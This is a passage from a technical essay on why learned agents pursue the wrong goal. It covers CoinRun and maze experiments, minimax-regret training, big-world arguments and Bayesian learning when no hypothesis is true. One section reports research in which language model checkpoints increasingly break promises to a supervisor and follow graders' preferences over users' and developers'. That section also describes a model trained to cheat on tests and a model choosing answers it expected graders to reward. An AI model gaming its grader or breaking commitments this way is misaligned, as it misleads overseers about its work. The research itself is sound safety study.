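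The agents may not have ignored the coin completely. They missed it less often than a policy would if it couldn't see the coin and hit it only by accident. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin's influence was weak at best.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at a random position in some training levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher shares reduced it further, whereas a larger share of exceptions did not solve the problem on the Waterbirds photographs. One possible reason is that 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, which an agent can play in many ways, while a network can memorize a few hundred photographs.

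Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level, but over a narrower range. An agent trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere. They tested each agent on 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 10 seeds.

The 2% result is good evidence that the policy class contained the right policy all along. Changing where the coin appears doesn't change the architecture, and the retrained agents still had to do well with the coin at the end, because it was there in 98% of their training levels. One set of weights could therefore do well on both the original training distribution and the test distribution, which rules out misspecification and structural conflict, so the original failure was underspecification. The last-fifth result also shows that the right policy was easy to reach, since the agent collected coins in places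 where they had never appeared during training.

The original 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the position of the coin. That variety made the agents skilled but didn't help them learn the right goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires both training varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy for the goal that stays correlated with the reward during training. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

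"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent trained to find a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the agent still went to the corner. Training with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner didn't stop the agent from using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This isn't very surprising, because an agent that heads for the corner will still end up close to cheese that is near it.

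An agent can also learn the proxy first and the goal later. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a maze in which the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Partway through training, the agent always headed for the corner region and took the cheese only if it could get it on the way. Later, it went straight to the cheese. At each stage, its policy became more complex and came closer to the best possible reward. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal because its training was incomplete, since the data favoured the right policy.

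Sometimes the environment changes only because the agent runs for longer. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world where apples give reward, monsters take it away and shields protect against monsters. In training episodes of 25 steps, there were almost always monsters around, so collecting shields was sensible. When these agents ran for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters and did not make this mistake.

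### Rare levels and worst-case regret

Developers can't always tell which feature of the environment to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes letting an adversary look for it. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose more than some amount $C$ of the true reward. In a maze with the cheese in its usual corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same actions, so the level is not distinguishing. Moving the cheese far enough from the corner makes the level distinguishing.

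Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in deployment, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem states that if $\alpha$ is no larger than the margin $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set contains a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true reward by more than $\beta C$. This is because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.005$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, such a policy loses at most 0.005 in training but more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows that a near-maximal average reward in training doesn't rule out this policy, but not that training will produce it.

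The proposed alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best reward any policy could get in a level and the reward the agent's policy gets. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, which amounts to minimizing average regret. Minimax training instead minimizes regret under the mixture of levels that is worst for the agent. According to the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also gets a true reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in deployment, whatever mixture of the same levels deployment contains.

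The theorem allows every possible policy and assumes that the agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and so in any mixture of levels. Unlike the density-ratio bound, this bound doesn't get worse as the rare levels become more common in deployment.

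Because the theorem allows every policy, it also excludes misspecification and structural conflict by assumption. If the agent can't see everything about a level, every policy may have some regret, and the paper's modified bound then has to account for the lowest regret that a fixed policy can achieve.

The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. The baseline was domain randomization, which samples training levels from a fixed distribution. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

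| Environment | Usual training level | Deployment level | Share of distinguishing levels that the baseline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Every key is worth collecting when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful, a mouse that has learned to gather keys wastes time on ones it doesn't need. Langosco and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in a similar game, where the agent sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

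The regret-based methods used an adversary that gave the agent more practice on levels where its estimated regret was high. In the environment with the cheese in the corner, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, which wasn't enough for the baseline. The strongest method could edit levels as well as replay them, and it calculated the best possible reward in each level exactly. It worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

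The weaker methods fell short of the theorem's guarantee for two main reasons. First, an adversary has to find distinguishing levels before it can use them. Each weaker method failed when the share of these levels was below some threshold, and when the training levels included none, only edits that could create them helped. Second, a developer usually doesn't know the best possible reward, so the practical estimator used the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in that level. In the levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so its regret looked low and the adversary tended to pass over the levels that mattered. The method that could edit levels did worse than the baseline in this setting.

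The approach also assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is reasonable when a program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but a much stronger assumption when the reward depends on judging a language model's work.

### Language models and their graders

When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores each output. The grader may be a set of tests for a piece of code or another model that judges an answer. As long as it rewards the behaviour the developers intended, a model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards will act the same as one that does what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the first model's behaviour *reward-seeking*. It is another policy that fits the training signal, just as running to the right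 fits the levels with the coin at the end.

To separate the two policies, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave them different beliefs. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows its developers, the copy that believes they value honesty should keep the promise more often. If it seeks reward, the copy that believes the grader rewards honesty should keep it more often.

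They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than either rate alone because both sets of documents discussed honesty and may have made the models more honest in general.

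A model might also become more responsive to anything it reads about anyone's preferences. The researchers checked this with 14 coding evaluations and harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. As training continued, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences from two other authorities, the models' tendency to favor one over the other stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This suggests that training specifically increased the grader's influence.

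The researchers also measured a version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training on one kind of bad behaviour therefore seems to have had wider effects, as in emergent misalignment.

It isn't clear how general these results are. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and training runs differ in many ways, so the null result doesn't refute the finding for o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind produces reward-seeking. The method can also give misleading results when a model recognizes the test. Højmark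 and colleagues quote a model that chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

### Does more varied training always help?

In CoinRun, more varied training worked because moving the coin made the two policies behave differently, and the right one earned more reward. Neither condition is easy to meet when a grader assigns the reward. Suppose a developer adds a new kind of task on which earlier proxies fail. A model whose strategy is to get full reward will still get it if it correctly anticipates the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that expanding the training distribution therefore produces no behaviour to penalize.

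A reward-seeking model loses reward when it mispredicts what the grader will reward, but further training may correct those predictions without changing the model's strategy.

Tasks with a faulty grader do separate the honest policy from the reward-seeking one, but they give the reward-seeker the higher score. Suppose 3% of tasks have no honest solution and the grader accepts a faked one. A model that refuses to cheat then scores three percentage points lower than a reward-seeker. If a policy must be within one point of the best score to count as near-optimal, the honest policy no longer qualifies, and the problem has changed from underspecification to structural conflict. Fixing the grader would make the two policies score equally again, but the reward would still not favor the honest one. Minimax regret does not help either, because it calculates regret from the same faulty reward and would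 direct more practice to these tasks.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

The basic mechanism resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple case, a proportion $p$ of a model's outputs have some trait, and each output becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward. If the average reward is $r_1$ with the trait, $r_0$ without it and $\bar r$ overall, then one round of training changes $p$ by

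$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)}{\bar r}.$$

A trait can therefore spread without contributing to the reward, as long as it tends to occur in outputs that receive more reward. The paper demonstrated this in a small simulation where the reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait correlated with quality became more common, and one negatively correlated with it became rarer. The equation also implies that a trait can't spread if no output has it ($p = 0$), and that selection is neutral if outputs with and without the trait receive the same reward on average ($r_1 = r_0$), as when two policies fit the training data equally well.

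A rough calculation shows how training in more varied environments could favor reasoning about the grader over specialized skills. Suppose a strategy takes over once it has earned reward 100 times. At the start, the model uses the right specialized skill in 1% of its attempts in each environment and reasons about the grader in 0.01% of attempts everywhere, and both strategies always earn reward. With one environment, the specialized skill takes over after 10,000 attempts, while grader reasoning would need a million. With 1,000 environments, each specialized skill still needs 10,000 attempts in its own environment, or 10 million attempts in total. Grader reasoning takes over after a million total attempts, when each specialized skill has earned reward only about 10 times.

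The strategies break even at 100 environments. If grader reasoning were 10 times rarer at the start, they would break even at 1,000. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar relationship. With enough variety, reward-seeking dominates however rare it is at first, and the boundary where it starts to dominate is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Varied training should favour general strategies over specialized ones, but reward-seeking isn't the only general strategy. Reading the instructions carefully and doing what the user meant also works in many environments. Whether training favours this or reward-seeking depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something the user didn't want. If graders were nearly perfect and pretrained models were strongly inclined to follow instructions, varied training could favour the intended policy. The o3 results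 suggest that this didn't happen in that run, but they come from a single series of checkpoints and don't isolate the effect of variety.

### Does an agent have a goal at all?

The descriptions "it wants to reach the end of the level", "it moves right" and "it goes to the wall" fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training equally well. Any policy is also optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives a point for each action the policy would take. If a policy doesn't determine a goal, it may be misleading to say that the agent learned the wrong one.

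Shah and colleagues give an example of how little choices can reveal. An assistant has to infer a traveller's preferences from two occasions on which she chose a direct night flight over flights with a stop. It scores each flight by adding up its cost, number of stops and whether it is at night, with weights $\theta_c$, $\theta_s$ and $\theta_n$. Her choices imply only that

$$3\theta_c \ge \theta_s, \qquad \theta_n \ge \theta_c + \theta_s, \qquad \theta_c + \theta_n \ge \theta_s.$$

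Her true weights, $(-1, -5, -3)$, satisfy all three conditions, but so do $(1, -5, 2)$, which represent someone who likes expensive flights at night. An assistant that learned these second weights would later book the worst flight available. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every weight changes no decision.

Further tests can narrow down the description of an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues put a wall that the agent could pass through at the end of the CoinRun levels. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it to the right every time, so its goal is better described as moving right than as reaching the wall. The agents also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made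 no significant difference. The policy and the critic had thus learned different proxies for the coin.

In other cases, the intended goal is itself unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and they did not have to decide that during training.

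To make the idea of a goal more precise, Langosco and colleagues compare how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees. In a simple grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, but only 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a single route and got lost elsewhere. However, the method requires a prior over possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which counts a goal as consistent with an agent's behaviour if the agent does well at it in a given setting. Several goals may qualify, and the network does not have to represent any of them.

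The objection is a good reason to use the word "goal" carefully, but the CoinRun failure still counts as underspecification. Some policies in the class earn high reward in both training and deployment, while the trained policy does so only in training, and that comparison doesn't involve goals. Describing the agent as pursuing a goal is useful mainly for predicting its behavior, for example that it will pass through the wall.

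The test for reward-seeking measures only how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, so it likewise does not assign a goal to the whole model. Højmark and colleagues treat the result as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs. A model might rely in ordinary conversation on what usually satisfies users, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments, so a low score in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

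## When is the hypothesis class itself too small?

CoinRun agents, Waterbirds classifiers and small sorting networks all failed on narrow tasks even though their hypothesis classes contained better predictors. But an agent that acts in the wider world may have no setting of its weights that describes its environment correctly, because that environment includes the agent itself and many things more complicated than the agent.

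### A learner inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is part of its environment must be smaller than the environment, so it can't store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. Such a model would also have to include the agent, and *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a complete self-model would be as big as the agent.

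A short rule can generate an enormous world, so the world's size alone doesn't quite determine whether a hypothesis class is too small to describe it. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on an infinite grid switch on or off depending on their eight neighbours. The rule fits in a sentence or two, yet the grid can simulate any computer. An agent inside such a world could store the rule, but it couldn't work out the consequences for the whole grid as fast as they happen.

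Gelb's version of the argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns computation. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses *irreflexivity* to mean that an agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than the agent. An environment that contains the agent is more complex than the agent, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe it exactly. The same applies to agents that model each other. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because Bob's model would have to contain Omega's perfect model of Bob.

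A commenter on Gelb's article objected that one can sometimes learn a rule without being able to run it. Suppose someone labels graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them, using one of two rules, and a learner has to find out which. One rule gives the size of the largest clique, a group of points that are all joined to each other. The other gives the size of the largest independent set, a group in which no two points are joined. Both sizes are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient learner can't simulate either rule on large graphs. But if the learner can choose a graph and ask for its label, it can choose one in which all $n$ points are joined to each other. The largest clique there has $n$ points and the largest independent set has one, so a single label identifies the rule. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the hypothesis class as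 a whole, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

The reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived. In the real world, according to the reply, it is extremely implausible that a single hypothesis class could include an exact description of the universe, be specifiable by people who don't already know everything about the universe, and be feasible to learn from.

The objection seems even weaker for neural networks. Each member of a network's hypothesis class is a predictor that computes an answer, so even a network that had identified "largest clique" as the rule would give wrong answers on large graphs if it couldn't compute the largest clique. We therefore think the exact truth about the real world almost certainly lies outside the hypothesis class of any network that acts in it.

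### How large does the misfit have to be?

A hypothesis class is misspecified, as defined here, only if every member's deployment risk exceeds the tolerable level $\tau$. A class can lack the exact truth without being misspecified, because a predictor can leave out most of the world and still be accurate enough for its task. For example, a cow classifier doesn't need to model itself or the stock market.

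Driving is a harder test because a car can't model other drivers exactly. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the interviewer said that many newer self-driving companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had probably had to compare the simulator with reality and correct it several times. A simulator leaves out nearly everything about the world, but it can be good enough for driving once people have fixed the omissions that affect driving.

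Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalize across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. A misfit that is harmless in a classifier could therefore matter in a general-purpose agent.

A hypothesis class can also fail completely when another agent exploits its limits. Suppose a network has to guess whether an opponent will play heads or tails, and the opponent has a copy of the network. The opponent can compute each guess in advance and play the other side, so the network loses every round whatever its weights are. A larger network would do no better as long as the opponent could run the copy, but access to a random coin would reduce the losses to about half. This is misspecification in the full sense, and it arises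 because only the opponent can predict the other player's move.

### What universal approximation leaves open

Neural networks can be misspecified despite the *universal approximation theorems*. According to these theorems, a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function as closely as one likes on a bounded set of inputs, provided that it has enough hidden units. But the number of units needed depends on the function and on the accuracy required. A developer chooses the architecture before knowing the target function, and is then limited to the predictors that architecture can express.

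How closely a small network can fit the parabola $y = x^2$ depends on the range of inputs. With a single input, a network with nine ReLU units in one hidden layer produces a graph made of at most ten straight pieces. On an interval of width $h$, the best straight line misses the parabola by $h^2/8$ somewhere. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, at least one piece must cover a width of 0.1 or more, so the largest error is at least 0.00125. If they run from 0 to 100, it is at least 12.5. Adding units would reduce either error, but no fixed number of units can keep the error bounded if the inputs have no upper limit.

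Very large networks have limits of the same kind. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ different settings. There are $2^{2^{44}}$, or about $2^{1.76 \times 10^{13}}$, ways to assign a yes or no to every string of 44 bits, so the network can't express them all. Nearly all of those assignments have no pattern, however, and nobody needs a network to learn them, which makes this limit less important.

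Limits on what a network can read matter more in practice. A language model with a fixed context window gives the same answer to two documents that differ only outside the window. Suppose the right answers are 0 and 1 and the documents are equally common. The answer that minimizes mean squared error is then 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25. A longer window could reduce this error, but more weights could not. A fixed number of layers also limits how much computation a transformer can do before each token, which is why some tasks require it to write down intermediate steps. A claim that a network is misspecified should therefore say what the network lacks, because extra weights, a longer context and more computation per answer fix different problems.

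### The big world hypothesis

Some reinforcement learning researchers think that agents normally have too little capacity. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes the *big world hypothesis* of Javed and Sutton (2024), which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". According to a summary by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Javed concluded in a 2023 talk that such an agent can't represent the best policy even with infinite data. Javed also argued that algorithms that work well when a network has more parameters than it needs can fail in a big world. In a Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents.

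Javed and Sutton conclude that agents should never stop learning. A small agent can't approximate everything well, but it can keep adjusting its approximation to whatever part of the world it is in. Fitting straight lines to the parabola shows how much this can help. The best single line for the whole range from 0 to 2 has a mean squared error of $\tfrac{16}{180}$, compared with $\tfrac{1}{180}$ for a line fitted to either half. If the inputs stay in one half for a long time and then move to the other, a learner that refits its line will eventually have a sixteenth of the error of the best fixed line, though a learner that could express quadratics would not need to refit at all.

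*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), roughly the idea that different networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. If that hypothesis is right, an agent trained in a sufficiently good simulated world should be able to act in the real one without further training. The two hypotheses may conflict less than they seem to, because networks could converge on an approximation that is adequate for many tasks but still leaves out some details of reality.

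### Missing capacity or failed optimization?

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment that stays bigger than the agent however much the agent grows. The agent occupies a finite region of an environment like the Game of Life, which has infinitely many cells and can run any algorithm. This answers the objection that any particular environment stops being big once the agent is large enough. The paper proves that such an agent always has finite capacity and that there is some behaviour it can't produce. For example, if its internal state can take only $N$ values and nothing outside influences it, its behaviour must start repeating within $N$ steps.

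This is the formal counterpart of the argument from size, and it has the same limitation, since the behaviour that the agent can't produce may be behaviour that no task requires. To connect capacity with performance, Lewandowski and colleagues gave the agent a goal called *interactivity*. Let $K(s)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs a sequence $s$. Interactivity is then

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),$$

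which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They proved that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

The second result depends heavily on the choice of goal. Nobody can compute $K$ in general, so the practical version compares the errors of two predictors of the agent's behaviour, a frozen one and one that keeps learning. The score is the amount by which learning reduces the error, so an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by construction. The theorem shows that some goals require agents of every size to keep learning, but not that ordinary tasks do.

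Lewandowski and colleagues also ran an experiment with no outside environment. At each step, a policy network took its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, as input and produced the next one. A linear predictor learned to forecast the actions, and training adjusted the policy to raise interactivity over the next ten steps. A deep network with ReLU activations failed to sustain interactivity, and its actions had no predictable structure. A deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions, sustained interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave. Adding width to the linear network helped a little, but adding depth helped much more.

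We don't think the ReLU network failed for lack of capacity. A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, and a ReLU network with twice as many units per layer can compute any function it can, because $x = \max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0)$. If the units have adjustable thresholds, the extra units aren't necessary, since the actions stay within a bounded range and the thresholds can keep every unit switched on. The benefit of depth also suggests that capacity wasn't the problem, because extra layers of the same width don't let a linear network express any new functions, but they change how quickly gradient descent can alter the function it computes.

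Optimization problems are the more likely explanation. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the ReLU network suffered from *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn. They also note that training a four-layer policy through ten steps is like training a 40-layer network, and that the resulting instability may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of network. As with Parity, the problem seems to be that training could not reach a good solution. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that hypothesis classes are too small, though it may be a useful test of learning algorithms.

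### A world in which more capacity always helps

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, proposed two criteria for simulated environments that would capture the big world hypothesis better than existing benchmarks. In such an environment, more capacity should always improve an agent's performance substantially, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning.

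Kumar and colleagues measure capacity $c$ by how much information about past observations the agent retains. Let $L(c)$ be the lowest long-run prediction error an agent of capacity $c$ can achieve, compared with a prediction from the full history. An environment meets the first criterion if $L(c)$ falls in proportion to $1/c^k$ for some positive $k$. With $k = 1$, ten times the capacity gives a tenth of the error. In many classical statistical problems the error falls exponentially instead, so extra capacity soon makes little difference. The idea comes from large language models, whose error falls as a power of the computation used.

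If error falls in proportion to capacity raised to the power $-k$, with $k > 0$, it eventually drops below any tolerance $\tau > 0$. Some finite agent is therefore good enough even in a big world, but it may be too large to build. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times the capacity if $k = 1$, but ten billion times the capacity if $k = 0.1$. Whether misspecification is a practical problem depends on $k$, which we can't infer just from the world being bigger than the agent.

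Kumar and colleagues tested a neural network on Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. On an infinite row, this system can run any program. They simulated 32 cells, gave a network 16 of them, and had it predict those 16 up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error.

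That fits the first criterion, but it doesn't prove that the smaller networks lacked the capacity for a better answer, because larger networks can also be easier to train. Some networks in the same experiments stopped learning because they lost plasticity, and at longer horizons they needed a penalty that kept their weights close to the initial values. Because half of the cells were hidden, part of the error also came from missing information that no network could recover from the visible cells.

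### How a small misfit grows

Covariate shift can also magnify a small misfit, an effect that Amortila and colleagues call misspecification amplification. Suppose the best predictor in a class is wrong by 0.1 on every input, while another is exactly right on 96% of training inputs and wrong by 0.5 on the other 4%. The two have the same mean squared error in training, but the second does far worse if deployment consists entirely of the 4%.

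In general, let $\delta$ be the best predictor's largest error on any input, and let $C$ again be the largest density ratio between deployment and training. The deployment error of empirical risk minimization can then come arbitrarily close to $C\delta^2$, while the best predictor's is at most $\delta^2$.

A better method could avoid this failure if some predictor in the class is close to the truth on every input, as in the example. The problem is then to find that predictor. If the only guarantee is that some predictor is close to the truth on average over the training inputs, the class might contain only the rival. In that case, no method that must return a member of the class can succeed, and the failure is misspecification.

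Amortila and colleagues found a method for the second case that needs no information about deployment. Their *disagreement-based regression* compares every pair of predictors only on the training inputs where the two differ by at least some threshold $\theta$:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F}\, \max_{g \in \mathcal F}\, \frac1n \sum_{i\,:\,|f(x_i) - g(x_i)| \ge \theta} \Big[(f(x_i) - y_i)^2 - (g(x_i) - y_i)^2\Big].$$

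With $\theta = 3\delta = 0.3$, the method ignores the 96% of inputs on which the two predictors in the example differ by only 0.1. On the remaining 4%, they differ by at least 0.4. The rival loses because it has 25 times the squared error on these rare inputs, and its small advantages on the common ones no longer offset that.

With enough data, the deployment error of this method is at most $17\delta^2$, whatever $C$ is. The guarantee improves on the worst case for empirical risk minimization only when $C$ exceeds 17, although the method may do much better than its guarantee, as it does here. A variant lowers the factor to 10 but needs more data. Nobody knows how to run the method efficiently on a large class. The threshold makes the objective discontinuous, and the method must consider every rival. Amortila and colleagues also leave open how often amplification causes trouble in practice.

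Reinforcement learning is a likely setting for failures caused by too small a hypothesis class, because covariate shift is routine there. Many agents learn a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward that follows from taking an action in a given situation. They fit it by regression to recorded experience, then choose the actions with the highest estimates. But the new policy may often reach situations that are rare in the recorded data, where a small misfit can become a large error.

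Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Let $C$ now be the largest ratio between how often any candidate policy would encounter a combination of situation and action and how often the data contain it. Ignoring constants and sampling error, a standard algorithm is guaranteed to lose at most $\delta\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best policy. Amortila and colleagues reduced this bound to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ by adding their disagreement filter to the algorithm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $C = 400$, the bounds are 20 and 1, out of a maximum total reward of 100.

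The result requires the class to contain a good value function and a close match for every target that the regression might use, and those targets depend on the agent's current estimates. The data also have to cover the candidate policies, as measured by $C$. Under a weaker form of coverage, which limits only how much the differences between certain predictors in the class can grow, earlier lower bounds imply that amplification is unavoidable. Amortila and colleagues found a similar divide for agents that collect their own data.

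### Frozen weights in a changing world

A network can also become wrong because the world changes after training. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton criticized large language models on the grounds that their weights never change once people start using them. Javed had no objection to extensive training before release, only to stopping there. (The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so they have a stake in the argument.)

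A network can fail because the right answer changes after training, even if its hypothesis class is large enough. Suppose the right answer to some question is a number that goes up or down by 1 at random each month. A frozen network that was right at the end of training will have an expected squared error of 12 a year later. A network that learns the latest value every month will have an expected squared error of 1 after the next change. Both can have the same architecture, and at every moment some setting of the weights gives the right answer.

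The type of failure the frozen network shows depends on whether its input includes the date. If it doesn't, the same question needs different answers at different times, so weights that would be right next year are wrong on the training data. This is a structural conflict. If the input does include the date, a flexible enough class contains a predictor that is right in every future month, but the training data doesn't distinguish it from many others. The failure is then underspecification, and a larger network would not help.

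In a theorem, Kumar and colleagues divide an agent's long-run prediction error into *forgetting*, the loss of useful information, and *implasticity*, the failure to take in useful information from new observations. If new observations keep containing information that would improve later predictions, an agent whose state no longer changes must have some error from implasticity.

Frozen weights don't quite meet that condition, because a language model's state also includes the text in its context window. With today's news in its context, a model can answer questions about it without any change to its weights, and Javed accepts that context can change a model's state. The problem returns when the model needs more new information than the window can hold, or a skill it can't learn from text in the window.

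Javed says that naively updating a whole model on a single new example badly damages what it already knows, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Developers usually freeze their models, but Javed mentions an exception: the code editor company Cursor, which, as far as he understands, updates its autocomplete model on large batches of data from many users. That limits the damage, but it doesn't let one user teach the model something specific. Sutton thinks forgetting can be cured by giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely move in response to a new example, and by steadily adding new, randomly initialized units. Javed expects that developers would have to train a model this way from the start, and could not simply apply the method to an existing one.

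## What does agent theory prove about a learner whose hypotheses exclude the truth?

One guarantee about a Bayesian learner's predictions still holds even if the world is too big for any of the learner's hypotheses to be exactly true. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability, then raises or lowers it depending on how well the hypothesis predicts what happens. The updated probability is called the posterior.

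Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and let $h(e)$ be the probability that $h$ gives to a whole sequence of observations $e$. The learner's own probability for the sequence is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

$$P(e) = \sum_g \pi(g)\,g(e) \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,h(e).$$

Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 P(e) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(e) + \log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

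The left side is the learner's cumulative log loss, because $P(e)$ is the product of the probabilities it gave to each observation in turn. The learner's loss therefore never exceeds that of $h$ by more than $\log_2(1/\pi(h))$ bits. If $h$ had a prior probability of one in a thousand, the difference is at most about 10 bits in total, however many predictions the learner makes.

The derivation does not require any hypothesis to be true, and the bound holds for every sequence, even one an adversary picks. Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts and the posterior to the learner's trust in them. The learner shifts its trust towards experts that predict better than it does, and ends up copying the best one before the loss exceeds the bound. The guarantee is relative to the best expert, so it is of little use if that expert predicts badly.

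### What the guarantee leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant list five other things that can go wrong without realizability. They don't give examples, but simple ones are easy to construct.

The learner's posterior can oscillate forever. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner's only hypotheses are that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so if the odds started even, ten more heads than tails makes them 1,024 to 1. As the flips continue, heads and tails alternate in the lead, and each lead eventually exceeds any limit. The learner therefore keeps switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

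The same learner is badly calibrated. It usually gives heads a probability close to 1/3 or 2/3, but heads comes up half the time in both cases.

Such a learner's estimate of a mean can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a game pays nothing 60% of the time and \$1,000 otherwise, for an average of \$400. If every hypothesis says that payouts are distributed symmetrically around some centre, with a density that falls exponentially with distance, the best-fitting centre is the median, which is zero. The learner will conclude that the average payout is about zero, and would do so even if the prize were a million dollars.

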